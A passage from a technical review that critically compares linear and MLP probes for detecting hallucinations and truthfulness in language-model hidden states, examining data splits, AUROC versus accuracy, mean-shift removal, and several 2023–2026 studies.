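Aiersilan averages each value over three runs with different random seeds, but does not say whether the test items change between runs. If they do, averaging could reduce the standard error of 0.033 to as little as 0.019. If only the starting weights change, averaging does not reduce the sampling error from the small number of test items.

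Only six of the 12 pairs of model and dataset are informative. On HaluEval and the synthetic set, the linear probe already scores between 0.997 and 1.000, so no other head could beat it by more than 0.003. The six informative pairs come from TruthfulQA and FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia. The MLP scores higher than the linear probe in three of these, lower in two and the same in one, with an average advantage of 0.003.

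Lee and colleagues' larger datasets provide much stronger evidence of a tie. Assuming equal classes and independent items, the formula gives standard errors of about 0.004 for TruthfulQA and 0.0014 for HaluEval. If r is again 0.9, the standard errors of the differences are below 0.002 and 0.001, respectively. An MLP advantage of 0.005 would probably have been visible on both datasets.

### Shared questions in training and test data

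Lee and colleagues' 4,135 items include about five answers to each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, so the items are not independent. Lee and colleagues balanced the classes across the five parts of the data but describe no step that keeps answers to the same question together. If they assigned answers individually, about 80% of the other answers to a test question were in the training set.

False answers to the same question often express the same misconception in different words. A probe could classify a test answer correctly because it resembles a training answer with the same label. Such resemblance should help a flexible head at least as much as a linear one, so it is unlikely to have hidden an MLP advantage. TruthfulQA is the only dataset where Lee and colleagues' MLP is ahead, but its lead of 0.001 is too small to interpret.

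Aiersilan also describes a split that balances the classes and mentions no grouping by question. With one true and one false answer per TruthfulQA question and a random split, the other answer to a test question is in the training set about 70% of the time, with the opposite label. A probe that had memorised the question with its training label would then get the test answer wrong. Here, shared questions would lower the score of a head that memorises, so they could hide an advantage the MLP would have on new questions.

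The synthetic set may contain exact duplicates. Aiersilan lists 78 facts with one true and one false statement each, or 156 statements, but the experiment uses 400. Unless the wording varies, the 200 true statements must include many duplicates, and most true test statements would also appear in the training set. In that case, the AUROC of 1.00 partly reflects memorization. Keeping all examples of a question or fact on the same side of the train-test split would avoid all these problems.

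### Equal AUROC but different accuracy

On the same synthetic set, Aiersilan's MLP is more accurate than the linear probe. With Llama, it classifies 98.8% of the statements correctly and the linear probe 93.3%, even though both have an AUROC of 1.00. Over three runs of 80 test items each, the MLP makes 3 errors and the linear probe makes 16.

Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on a threshold, which Aiersilan fixes at a probability of 0.5. Suppose a probe gives true statements scores between 0.70 and 0.95 and false ones scores between 0.10 and 0.60. Every true statement scores higher than every false one, so AUROC is 1. But a threshold of 0.5 misclassifies every false statement that scores above it, while a threshold of 0.65 classifies all the statements correctly.

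Aiersilan's F1 scores suggest that the linear probe had this problem. F1 is another measure of classification at a fixed threshold:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of true statements that the probe accepts, FP the number of false ones it accepts, and FN the number of true ones it rejects. The three runs include 120 true statements in total. F1 would be 240/256, or 0.938, if all 16 errors were false statements that the probe accepted, and 208/224, or 0.929, if all 16 were true statements that it rejected. The reported value is 0.938, which matches the first case, and the results for Mistral and Qwen fit the same pattern.

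So the linear probe's scores are in nearly the right order but too high overall, possibly because 90 training steps were too few to centre them. Choosing the threshold on the 40 items Aiersilan had set aside for validation would probably have removed most of the difference in accuracy. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence for nonlinear structure, but they matter to anyone who plans to use a probe with its default threshold.

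### Few labels and rare classes

With few training examples, even logistic regression on the full hidden state can be too flexible. Lee and colleagues compared it with partial least squares, a linear method that finds a few directions in which the hidden states vary together with the labels, then classifies using only those. Partial least squares with three directions did better with up to 200 labelled examples, while full logistic regression did better from 500 onwards. Aiersilan's 280 training examples fall between 200 and 500, so it is unclear which linear method would have done better.

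Similar evidence comes from answers that the models wrote themselves. In *P2LD*, a conference paper without peer review, Inoue (2026) tested a low-rank linear method against an MLP with three hidden layers. The linear method reduces the change in the hidden state between each pair of neighbouring layers to a single number and applies logistic regression to those numbers. Qwen3-30B has 48 layers, so the regression has 47 inputs.

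With four labelled answers from Qwen3-30B, the low-rank linear method averaged 0.86 and the MLP 0.72. The averages were 0.89 and 0.85 with 32 labels, and 0.938 and 0.927 with 4,000. The linear method uses every layer while the MLP uses only one, so its advantage isn't due only to having fewer parameters. But the gap is widest with the fewest labels, which is consistent with the MLP overfitting.

A large dataset can have the same problem if one class is rare. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) studied questions in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. Three language models answered the questions from a given passage, so this is also the own-text setting. Singh counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with a reference answer. The probes were logistic regression and an MLP with one hidden layer of 64 units, and they read the hidden state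 at the end of either the prompt or the answer.

All three models did much worse in Hindi and Hinglish. Llama's answers were faithful 24% of the time, Qwen's 3% to 6% and Mistral's less than 1%. Only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers were faithful. With three-fold cross-validation, each training set therefore had only 11 or 12 faithful answers for training an MLP with about 262,000 parameters.

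The MLP scored lower than the linear probe in all eight comparisons where fewer than 6% of the answers were faithful. The worst case was Mistral on Hinglish at the end of the prompt, where the MLP scored 0.699 and the linear probe 0.893. In the other ten comparisons (all six in English and Llama's four in Hindi and Hinglish), the MLP scored 0.001 to 0.030 higher.

Singh attributes the large drops to overfitting on the rare class, which fits this pattern. Two of Singh's other choices may have widened the gap. Singh gave the rare class extra weight when training the linear probe but mentions no such weighting for the MLP. Singh also picked the layer where the linear probe scored best, which favours that probe most when the scores are noisy. The MLP's small gains in English might disappear with a better choice of C, which sets the linear probe's penalty, because Singh reports no tuning of it.

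### What supplied answers cannot show

A tie between two heads does not show that either detects falsehood. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to separate true from false answers using six surface features, including the number of words, the number of negations and the share of hedging words. Their logistic regression used neither hidden states nor the question, and it reached an AUROC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA and 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering set. They kept both answers to each question in the same data split.

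In that HaluEval set, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. Aiersilan's probes score 0.997 or 0.998 on it, so most of their success could come from detecting length. If the hidden state reflects length in a simple way, a linear head and an MLP will both do well, and comparing them will not help much in understanding how the model represents truth.

Lee and colleagues did check for length, which on its own gave an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval's dialogues and 0.511 on FaithDial. But negation is a stronger cue than length in TruthfulQA. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the features based on negation, their AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.592. Many of the questions are about popular misconceptions, so the correct answer is often a denial. A probe could exploit this without relying on length.

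The six features still score far below the probes, which score between 0.90 and 0.94 on TruthfulQA. Part of that difference may come from the language model's knowledge of the facts, and part from habits of wording that its hidden states can capture but that are too subtle for a count of negations. Adding a nonlinear layer to the probe doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because either kind of information could be encoded linearly or nonlinearly.

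Inoue used HaluEval's questions but discarded its supplied answers, because they may contain words that the model would never have produced. The hidden states could then reflect how unlikely the text is under the model, as well as any information about whether it is false. In a small test by Lee and colleagues, a direction learned from supplied answers did no better than chance on answers that the model had generated.

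## Geometric analyses of the hidden states

When a linear probe and an MLP perform equally well, that particular MLP gained nothing from its extra layers. To learn why, researchers have looked at how correct and hallucinated items are arranged in the space of hidden states. Most of their tests detect only linear structure, so they can give the same result whether or not nonlinear structure is present.

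### A signal that only a nonlinear head can find

A small example that a linear probe cannot separate has four hidden states of two numbers each. Let (1, 1) and (−1, −1) be correct, and let (1, −1) and (−1, 1) be hallucinated, so that the label depends on the product of the two numbers. Of the 16 possible labellings of these four states, only this one and its reverse cannot be separated by a straight line.

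Both classes have the same average, (0, 0). Logistic regression learns zero weights and gives every item a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit per label. Other weights give a higher loss. For example, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, two of the items get a probability of 0.73 for their actual label and the other two get 0.27, for an average loss of 1.17 bits. AUROC is 0.5 in every direction because, apart from ties, one class always occupies the two outer places in the ranking and the other occupies the two inner ones.

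An MLP with two hidden units solves the problem perfectly. If g(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise, the score

g(x₁ + x₂) + g(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

is 1 for both correct items and −1 for both hallucinated ones.

### Negation and the truth of a statement

Suppose a language model reads "The city of Bhopal is not in India" and works out whether the city and country match and whether the sentence contains a negation. A statement of this kind is true if exactly one of these holds. If a match is coded as 1 and a mismatch as −1, and a negation as −1 and its absence as 1, truth is the product of the two features. If the hidden state contained both features but not their product, a linear head would fail on a balanced mixture of statements and an MLP would succeed.

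Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found something close to this in Llama-3-8B. They took statements on six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version, and approximated the hidden state at the end of a statement as

h ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μᵢ is the average hidden state of the statement's dataset, with affirmative and negated versions counted as separate datasets. τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a second truth direction that reverses under negation because its coefficient is τp.

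Along t_P alone, AUROC is close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The hidden states also encode whether a statement is negated. Without t_G, truth would therefore be the product of these two coordinates, as in the four-point example.

The direction t_G separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements combined. A linear probe trained on both kinds can find it, and logistic regression reached 94.6% accuracy on topics outside its training data. A linear probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of t_G and t_P, which explains why such probes fail on negated statements. This failure comes from the training data, so there is no reason to expect a nonlinear head trained on the same statements to do better.

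An MLP could still use the product term. It could detect whether a statement is negated, adjust the sign of the t_P projection accordingly and add the result to the evidence from t_G. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear classifier on both directions might be more accurate, but they did not test this. t_G already scored 0.98, which left little room for improvement on these simple statements.

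They also concluded that two dimensions capture most of the linear truth signal, and found no important third dimension when they added German sentences and statements joined by "and" or "or". Their method averages the true statements and the false statements within each dataset, then counts the dimensions in which those averages vary. This averaging would hide a four-point pattern within a dataset. They acknowledge that other kinds of statement might reveal more linear or nonlinear structure.

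### From the mean shift to logistic regression

Lee and colleagues made a similar analysis of hallucination benchmarks. They start from the mean shift,

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average hidden state of the hallucinated items and μ₀ that of the correct ones. Scoring each item by δ·h, its position along this direction, gives an AUROC of 0.834, averaged over the three models and three datasets. This is the simplest linear probe, as it needs only two averages and no further training. The mean shift accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in the hidden states, so most of the variation between items has nothing to do with it.

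That variation matters because it adds noise to the score. R. A. Fisher's linear discriminant takes it into account with the direction

w = S⁻¹δ

where S is the within-class covariance matrix. It records how much each number in the hidden state varies within a class and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance S, a direction w has an AUROC of

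Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀSw))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fisher's direction gives the highest possible value.

A made-up example shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose hallucinated items are on average 1 unit higher than correct ones on the first of two numbers and no different on the second, so δ = (1, 0). Both numbers have a variance of 1 within each class, and their correlation is 0.9. Projection onto δ uses only the first number and has an AUROC of 0.76. Fisher's direction is proportional to (1, −0.9) and has an AUROC of 0.95. It does better because it uses the second number, which can't separate the classes by itself, to subtract most of the noise that the two numbers share.

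Lee and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.834 and their best linear probe's score as evidence of "discriminative structure beyond" the mean shift. But in the example, the gap is even larger even though the classes differ only by a mean shift.

Fisher's direction is hard to estimate from real hidden states. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Lee and colleagues train on about 3,300 TruthfulQA items at a time, too few for the estimate of S to have an inverse. With somewhat more data, the inverse exists but is unreliable. If the true variance in some direction is 1 and the estimate is 0.01, the inverse makes that direction's weight 100 times too large.

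Shrinkage reduces this problem by mixing the estimate Ŝ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

S_shrunk = (1 − a)Ŝ + avI

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and a is a number between 0 and 1. With v = 1 and a = 0.1, the estimate of 0.01 becomes 0.109, and the weight is about 9 times too large instead of 100 times. Fisher's discriminant with shrinkage reached an average AUROC of 0.920, while logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty reached 0.952, the same as the MLP.

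| Classifier | How it chooses w | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the mean shift | w = δ | 0.834 |
| Fisher's discriminant with shrinkage | w = S_shrunk⁻¹δ | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with L2 penalty | minimises penalised log loss | 0.952 |

Lee and colleagues report that shrinkage closes about 73% of the gap. The calculation is

(0.920 − 0.834) / (0.952 − 0.834) = 0.086 / 0.118 = 0.73

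They conclude that apparent complexity in the signal mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating the covariance "rather than exploitable non-linearity". But all three classifiers are linear. Each compares w·h with a threshold, and only the method for choosing w differs, so nonlinear structure could not have caused any part of the gap between them.

The 73% doesn't measure estimation difficulty very well either, because it comes from comparing a classifier that ignores the covariance with one that uses a shrunken estimate. Measuring the effect of estimation error would require comparing Fisher's discriminant with and without shrinkage. The column that Lee and colleagues label "Fisher" actually contains scores for projection onto δ. Another of their tests provides better evidence. They rescaled the hidden states to have equal variance in all directions before applying logistic regression,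 which amplified the noise in directions with little variance, and AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790.

Lee and colleagues also compared the shapes of the two classes. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best possible boundary is flat and an MLP cannot improve on a linear probe. If the covariances differ, the best boundary is curved. On TruthfulQA, the 20 largest eigenvalues of each class's covariance matrix, which measure the class's spread along its main directions, had correlations between 0.964 and 0.982 across the two classes.

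The four-point example would pass this test perfectly. Its correct items spread out along one diagonal and its hallucinated items along the other, so both covariance matrices have eigenvalues of 2 and 0. Comparing only the eigenvalues misses this difference in direction. Lee and colleagues' plot, which shows the two classes overlapping in directions other than the mean shift, has a similar weakness, because the classes in the four-point example also overlap completely on each coordinate taken separately.

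### Removing the mean shift

Lee and colleagues' most striking result comes from removing δ. With u as the vector of length 1 in the direction of δ, the remainder of each hidden state is

r = h − (u·h)u

Detection from r averaged an AUROC of 0.499. The paper takes this as confirmation that the mean shift is necessary and, together with the other results, that the shift dominates the signal.

Logistic regression must fail here on any data, because removing δ makes the two class averages equal. For any weights w and constant b, the average score w·r + b is therefore the same number m in both classes. The loss is log(1 + e^(−s)) on a hallucinated item with score s and log(1 + e^s) on a correct one. Both functions are convex (they curve upwards), so the average loss in each class is at least the loss at m. The probe's total loss therefore can't be lower than that of a probe with zero weights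 and b = m, which gives every item the score m.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved this in *LEACE* for all convex losses and any number of classes. They also proved the converse for log loss, that the class means must be equal if no linear head can do better than a constant prediction. For two classes, a linear edit therefore removes everything a linear head can use if and only if it removes the direction δ. An L2 penalty doesn't change the result, since the penalty is zero when the weights are zero.

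The result would hold even if the labels were meaningless. A linear head in 4,096 dimensions can normally fit any labelling of 3,300 hidden states. Suppose we assign the labels at random, compute δ from them and remove it. Every linear head then gives the two classes the same average score, so none can separate them. Logistic regression would go from a perfect fit to a constant prediction, even though there was no hallucination signal to remove.

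Lee and colleagues computed δ separately from each training set, which they describe as a precaution against artefacts. However, they appear to have then trained the probe on the same set, which would guarantee the collapse. A constant prediction has an AUROC of 0.5 on any test set, and their nine results lie between 0.490 and 0.506. They also subtracted each item's class average from its hidden state and got an AUROC of 0.503. The same theorem applies here because both classes then have a mean of zero.

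A linear score can be useful even if its average is the same for hallucinated and correct items. Suppose three quarters of the hallucinated items score 1, the rest score −3, and every correct item scores 0. Both averages are 0, yet the AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression would give this score no weight, because the few items at −3 would add too much to the loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a probe fitted after such a removal scores exactly 0.5 on the fitting data by construction, and that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal.

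The collapse therefore provides no evidence about nonlinear structure, and there is reason to suspect that some would survive. In Bürger and colleagues' approximation, the mean shift for a balanced mixture of statements lies along t_G. Removing that direction leaves most of t_P, unless the two directions nearly coincide, and probably the information about negation too. An MLP could combine t_P with the negation information to recover a statement's truth even if logistic regression performed at chance.

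Training an MLP on r would test this. Lee and colleagues define their decomposition with unregularised logistic regression and report MLP scores only for intact hidden states. Those scores limit how much nonlinear structure can add to a linear probe on their benchmarks, but the hidden states could still contain the same information in both linear and nonlinear form.

He and colleagues used a stronger design, though with image models. They computed the removal on one group of people, trained new logistic regression and MLP classifiers on a second, and tested them on a third. In chest X-rays, they removed the average difference between patients with and without a chest tube, but the classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. This resembles the negation problem, because a signal that cancels out over the whole dataset can remain within each part of it.

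### Removing a probe's own direction

Other experiments seem to contradict Lee and colleagues, because removing one direction barely changed the accuracy of a new linear probe. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trained small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Jiang fitted a linear probe for the correct answer, removed the direction of the probe's weight vector from the hidden states, and fitted a new probe. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

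Jiang explains this with a hidden state that stores the label y twice, as (y, y). A probe may use only the first number, and removing that probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can recover the label perfectly. The mean shift for the same hidden states points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0). The two results don't contradict each other, because Jiang removed the direction of one probe's weights, which usually leaves a difference between the class averages, while Lee and colleagues removed the direction of that difference.

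Jiang then removed probe directions one at a time from the 128-dimensional hidden states, stopping when new linear probes did no better than chance or after 100 directions. For a two-class task, removing only the direction between the two class means would have had the same effect on the training data. The longer procedure was still a useful test of the models themselves, because deleting the collected directions usually destroyed their performance on the bit-counting task, while deleting the same number of random directions did almost no harm.

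The one exception was a run of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe reached only 51.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but the model still solved the task as well as before. It may have been using a nonlinear form of the answer that linear probes couldn't detect, though a single run is weak evidence. Jiang notes that removing all nonlinear forms of a quantity is still an open problem.

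### Moving hidden states along the mean shift

Lee and colleagues also tested whether δ affects what a model does. They added multiples of u to the hidden states at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, then measured its accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which count as correct if the model gives the right choice the highest probability. Accuracy changed by 5.8 percentage points, or about 47 of the 817 questions, between multiples of −2 and 2. Ten random directions gave accuracies between 32.1% and 34.2%. The mean shift gave higher accuracy than all ten at one end of the range and lower accuracy than any of them at the other.

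This is some evidence that the model responds to δ, but with only ten controls, a direction with no special effect would beat them all about once in eleven tries. The sign of δ is also unclear, because Lee and colleagues define δ as pointing towards hallucinated items but describe adding a positive multiple of it as moving away from hallucination.

TruthfulQA is also biased towards denials. If δ partly encodes denial, moving along it could raise the probability of choices that contain a denial and improve accuracy without making the model more truthful. Random directions don't control for this. A direction that separates denials from affirmations regardless of truth would be a better comparison.

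Moving hidden states along the weight vector of logistic regression had a weaker and less regular effect than moving them along δ, with accuracies between 32.5% and 33.0%, even though the weight vector detects hallucinations much better than δ. Noise cancellation could explain this. In the example with two correlated numbers, the best detector has weights (1, −0.9), but hallucinated and correct items don't differ on the second number. Moving a hidden state along these weights changes the second number too, which produces a combination that neither class normally contains.

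### Mean shifts in different datasets

Lee and colleagues found that the mean shifts of TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial are nearly at right angles to one another, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.12 (an angle of 83 degrees). Random directions in a space this large would average about 0.013, so the datasets do have a little in common. Across six transfers from one dataset to another, a higher cosine went with a higher AUROC on the new dataset (a correlation of 0.86).

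Lee and colleagues then divided TruthfulQA into two halves with different categories of question. The mean shifts of the two halves had a cosine of 0.849. They conclude that the datasets contain different types of hallucination with different geometry, and that formatting or other artefacts are not the main cause. The comparison doesn't settle this, because both halves have the same format, style of answer and tendency towards denial, so artefacts of the dataset would also make their mean shifts similar.

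Different mean shifts do not require a nonlinear head. If three directions of equal length have pairwise cosines of 0.12, their average has a cosine of about 0.64 with each of them, so one linear head trained on all three datasets could detect part of each signal. An MLP would have a clear advantage if a direction indicated truth in one dataset and falsehood in another, as t_P does for affirmative and negated statements. The cosine would then be close to −1. Lee and colleagues report only absolute values, but these are too small for a complete reversal.

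*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly proposes that general truth directions coexist with directions specific to one domain. A general direction might be a combination of the specific ones, useful for detection even if the model uses only the specific ones. In support of this, the specific directions worked better for changing a model's behaviour. A version of the cosine that accounts for how widely the hidden states vary in each direction also predicted almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.95) how well a probe transfers from one domain to another. The ordinary cosine ignores this variation, so two mean shifts at nearly right angles may make two probes seem more different than they are.

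The mean shift also changes when the model writes the answers itself. Lee and colleagues collected 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to TruthfulQA's questions, 370 of them hallucinated. The mean shift between the hallucinated and correct answers had a cosine similarity of −0.095 with the mean shift from the supplied answers, even though the model and the questions were the same.

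## Experiments on the model's own text

The main published claim in favor of MLP probes concerns text that language models write themselves. Liang and Wang argue that linear probes capture only shallow patterns in the hidden states. They report that replacing a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B with an MLP raises AUROC on long factual answers from 0.902 to 0.953. This gain is about 25 times the largest difference Lee and colleagues found between heads on supplied answers.

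### A token-level MLP probe

Liang and Wang used labels from Obeso and colleagues, who had Claude check the entities in long answers. The prompts came from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and from LongFact++, an expansion about ten times as large that adds biographies, citations and court cases. Liang and Wang trained both heads on answers to these prompts and tested them on four sets. Qwen wrote the answers in LongFact and LongFact-Augmented. Llama-3.1-8B wrote those in HealthBench (medical questions) and TriviaQA, so for these two sets the probes used Qwen's hidden states to detect hallucinations in another model's text.

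The table gives their results, with the linear probe first and the MLP second.

| Test set | Reported AUROC | R@0.1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 / 0.953 | 0.689 / 0.702 | 0.883 / 0.890 | 0.528 / 0.572 |
| LongFact-Augmented | 0.889 / 0.940 | 0.610 / 0.640 | 0.304 / 0.483 | 0.580 / 0.078 |
| HealthBench | 0.965 / 0.955 | 0.735 / 0.770 | 0.396 / 0.323 | 0.380 / 0.490 |
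| TriviaQA | 0.834 / 0.922 | 0.173 / 0.689 | 0.118 / 0.389 | 0.326 / 0.448 |

The MLP takes the hidden state of one token and passes it through a series of narrowing layers. Nonlinear functions and normalisation steps, which keep the numbers in a stable range, separate the layers. The output is the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. Training minimises a sum of four terms, with the λs setting their relative weights:

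L = L_focal + λ_span L_span + λ_sparse L_sparse + λ_KL L_KL

Focal loss is a version of log loss that reduces the influence of easy tokens. In its standard form it is

−(1 − p)^γ log p

where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. With the common choice γ = 2, a token at p = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its ordinary log loss, while one at p = 0.5 keeps 25%. Training therefore concentrates on difficult tokens instead of the many ordinary words that are easy to classify.

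The span term combines the scores zᵢ of an entity's tokens into one score. A softmax-weighted average does this by giving high-scoring tokens more weight:

z_span = Σ e^(zᵢ) zᵢ / Σ e^(zᵢ)

For tokens that score 0, 1 and 3, the combined score is 2.65, close to the maximum of 3 and well above the plain average of 1.33. Unlike the maximum, it depends on every token, so each token in the entity contributes to training. Liang and Wang apply focal loss to this score as well.

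The sparsity term penalises a probe that gives high scores to many tokens at once. The KL term penalises changes in the language model's next-token probabilities. To make training more stable, Liang and Wang also ignore the labels of spans that contain a token with a very low probability under the language model.

### The linear probe's loss

Liang and Wang present the four-part loss as part of their MLP method and never state which loss they used for the linear baseline. A linear head could use all the same terms, and Obeso and colleagues already train theirs with more than a plain log loss:

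L = (1 − ω) Σ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ BCE(y_s, max pᵢ)

BCE is the log loss for two classes. The first sum runs over all tokens, with a weight wᵢ of 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest. The second sum runs over entities and compares each entity's label y_s with its highest token probability. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later only has to assign a high probability to one token in each hallucinated entity.

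The choice of loss could easily explain the gap between the heads. When Liang and Wang removed one term at a time from the MLP's loss, R@0.1 fell by 0.441 without the focal term, 0.171 without the span term, 0.139 without the sparsity term and 0.055 without the KL term. The MLP's advantage over the linear probe in R@0.1 is at most 0.035 on every test set except TriviaQA. If the linear probe was trained without one of these terms, and adding it would have helped about as much as it helped the MLP, the linear probe might have done at least as well as the MLP.

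Removing the KL term should make no difference, because a probe on a frozen model can't change the model's next-token probabilities and the term is therefore always zero. The fall of 0.055 when it was removed means either that two otherwise identical runs can differ by more than the gap between the heads, or that the model wasn't frozen. Liang and Wang say they froze it, but they also say the KL term keeps a model with LoRA adapters close to the original. They also report a better language-modelling loss with the MLP than with the linear probe, which is impossible if both probes read the same frozen model.

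If Liang and Wang did train adapters in some runs, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the nonlinear layers. They also describe the improvement in the probes' own training loss as limited and infer that both heads fit the hidden states about equally well. That is hard to reconcile with a large nonlinear signal that only the MLP can use.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Liang and Wang also report accuracy, which equals AUROC to four decimal places in all eight rows for the two probes. Only accuracy depends on a threshold, so eight exact matches are almost certainly a copying error. It is unclear which measure the numbers represent.

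Precision P is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall R is the share of hallucinated tokens that the probe flags. For every hallucinated token in the test set, a probe misses 1 − R on average and wrongly flags R(1/P − 1) correct ones. Dividing the total error rate by the sum of these gives the share of tokens that are hallucinated:

share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)]

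Both heads judge the same tokens, so if the numbers are accuracies, both rows for a test set should give the same share. The shares nearly match on HealthBench (2.94% for the linear probe and 2.93% for the MLP), differ somewhat on LongFact-Augmented (6.3% and 5.9%) and TriviaQA (5.3% and 6.2%), and differ widely on LongFact (18.0% and 9.5%). The HealthBench numbers are therefore probably accuracies, but this explanation doesn't fit the whole table.

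If these figures are accuracies, they are poor measures of probe quality. On HealthBench, where 2.9% of tokens are hallucinated, a probe that never flags anything would be 97.1% accurate, better than both heads. On LongFact-Augmented, the MLP's recall of 0.078 and its precision imply that it flags about 1% of tokens, while the linear probe flags about 12%. The rise from 0.889 to 0.940 would then come from flagging fewer tokens, and a probe that flagged nothing would score 0.941.

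R@0.1 is better for comparison because it fixes the rate of false alarms. The MLP's R@0.1 is higher by 0.013 on LongFact, 0.029 on LongFact-Augmented and 0.035 on HealthBench. If the scores of each class were normally distributed with equal variance, these gains would correspond to an AUROC improvement of about 0.005 to 0.012. This rough conversion suggests an advantage much smaller than 0.05. Liang and Wang do not report variation between runs.

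The TriviaQA scores are harder to trust. The linear probe's R@0.1 of 0.1730 equals, to four decimal places, the F1 score calculated from its precision and recall. The MLP's 0.6891 is the same as the linear probe's R@0.1 on LongFact. Either match could be a coincidence, but together they make the apparent fourfold improvement in R@0.1 doubtful. Liang and Wang also claim that precision on TriviaQA rose by more than 270%, but an increase from 0.118 to 0.389 is only 230%.

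### Names, ordinary words and another model's answers

For TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues had Llama answer each question five times, kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and balanced the two groups. This separates the questions Llama can reliably answer from those it can't, but Liang and Wang's probes use the hidden states of Qwen, which may be able to answer some of the questions that Llama got wrong.

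The unit of evaluation also differs. Obeso and colleagues score whole entities and leave out the words between them, whereas Liang and Wang score tokens. About half of the TriviaQA answers are wrong, so if only 5% or 6% of the scored tokens are hallucinated, nearly nine tenths of all scored tokens must lie outside the answers. A probe can then get a high AUROC partly by distinguishing names and dates from ordinary words.

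Suppose that 80% of the correct tokens are ordinary words that all score below every hallucinated token. The other 20% belong to real entities, and the AUROC for separating hallucinated tokens from these is only 0.75. The overall AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95. An MLP that was better only at giving ordinary words low scores would appear to be better at detecting hallucinations.

### A cleaner comparison

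To measure what the nonlinear layers add, a researcher would train a linear head and a nonlinear head on the same hidden states of a frozen model, with the same labels and loss. All the text would be the model's own output. The researcher would search equally over penalties and learning rates for each head, and keep all tokens from one answer on the same side of the train-test split. Scoring entities as well as tokens would show whether an advantage came from ordinary words, and repeating the training with different seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

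The most useful comparison would train each head once with a simple loss and once with the four-part loss, for four experiments in total. If Liang and Wang trained the linear probe with a simple loss, they ran only two of these, and any difference in the results could come from the head, the loss or both.

The heads would also have to use the same layer, or each would need its own search over layers. Lee and colleagues note that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on the layer, citing *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han and colleagues, 2025) among others. Liang and Wang normally place their probes at 95% of the model's depth, which is layer 26 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B.

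They also searched for a better layer with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. They tried three random layers and then ran five more rounds, although they could feasibly have trained a probe at all 28 layers. Their best layer for Qwen was number 29, which exists only if the model's input embeddings are counted as a layer. They don't say whether the linear probe and the MLP used the same layer in the main comparison.

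### Five nonlinear heads on weak labels

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) compared five heads of increasing complexity. The heads judged LLaMA-2-7B's own answers to questions about short passages from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Another language model, Mistral-7B, labeled each answer as supported by the passage or not, and the researchers trained the heads on these labels. They call this weak supervision because no person checked the labels.

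The experiments used 10,500 answers for training and validation and another 5,000 for testing. The data for each answer were the hidden states of all 32 layers for up to 96 generated tokens, at most 3,072 vectors. Three of the heads are small transformers, which use attention to weight the vectors. The last column comes from a diagnostic run on about 10,000 answers from the training and validation pool.

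| Head | Treatment of the 3,072 vectors | Test AUROC | AUROC on training pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on one average | averages them all, then applies an MLP | 0.744 | 0.953 |
| MLP for each layer | averages over tokens, applies an MLP to each layer and adds the results | 0.807 | 0.866 |
| Full transformer | attention among all layers and tokens | 0.849 | 0.926 |
| Hierarchical transformer | attention within each layer, then across layers | 0.858 | 0.895 |
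| Cross-layer attention | attention across layers at each token, then across tokens | 0.829 | 0.919 |

The best head scores 0.114 higher than the simplest one on the test set. Salehmohamed and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across layers and that more capable heads detect it better. But the heads also receive different information. The simplest one averages 3,072 vectors into one before applying its MLP, and even a larger MLP could not recover the information lost in averaging. Inoue's linear method, which used every layer, beat an MLP that used only one, so using more layers can matter more than nonlinearity.

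None of the five heads is linear. Logistic regression on the same single average would have shown whether the simplest head benefits from its nonlinear layers. A linear head on the 32 layer averages would have been a fair baseline for the second MLP. Without these tests, the results don't show how much of the improvement requires a nonlinear head.

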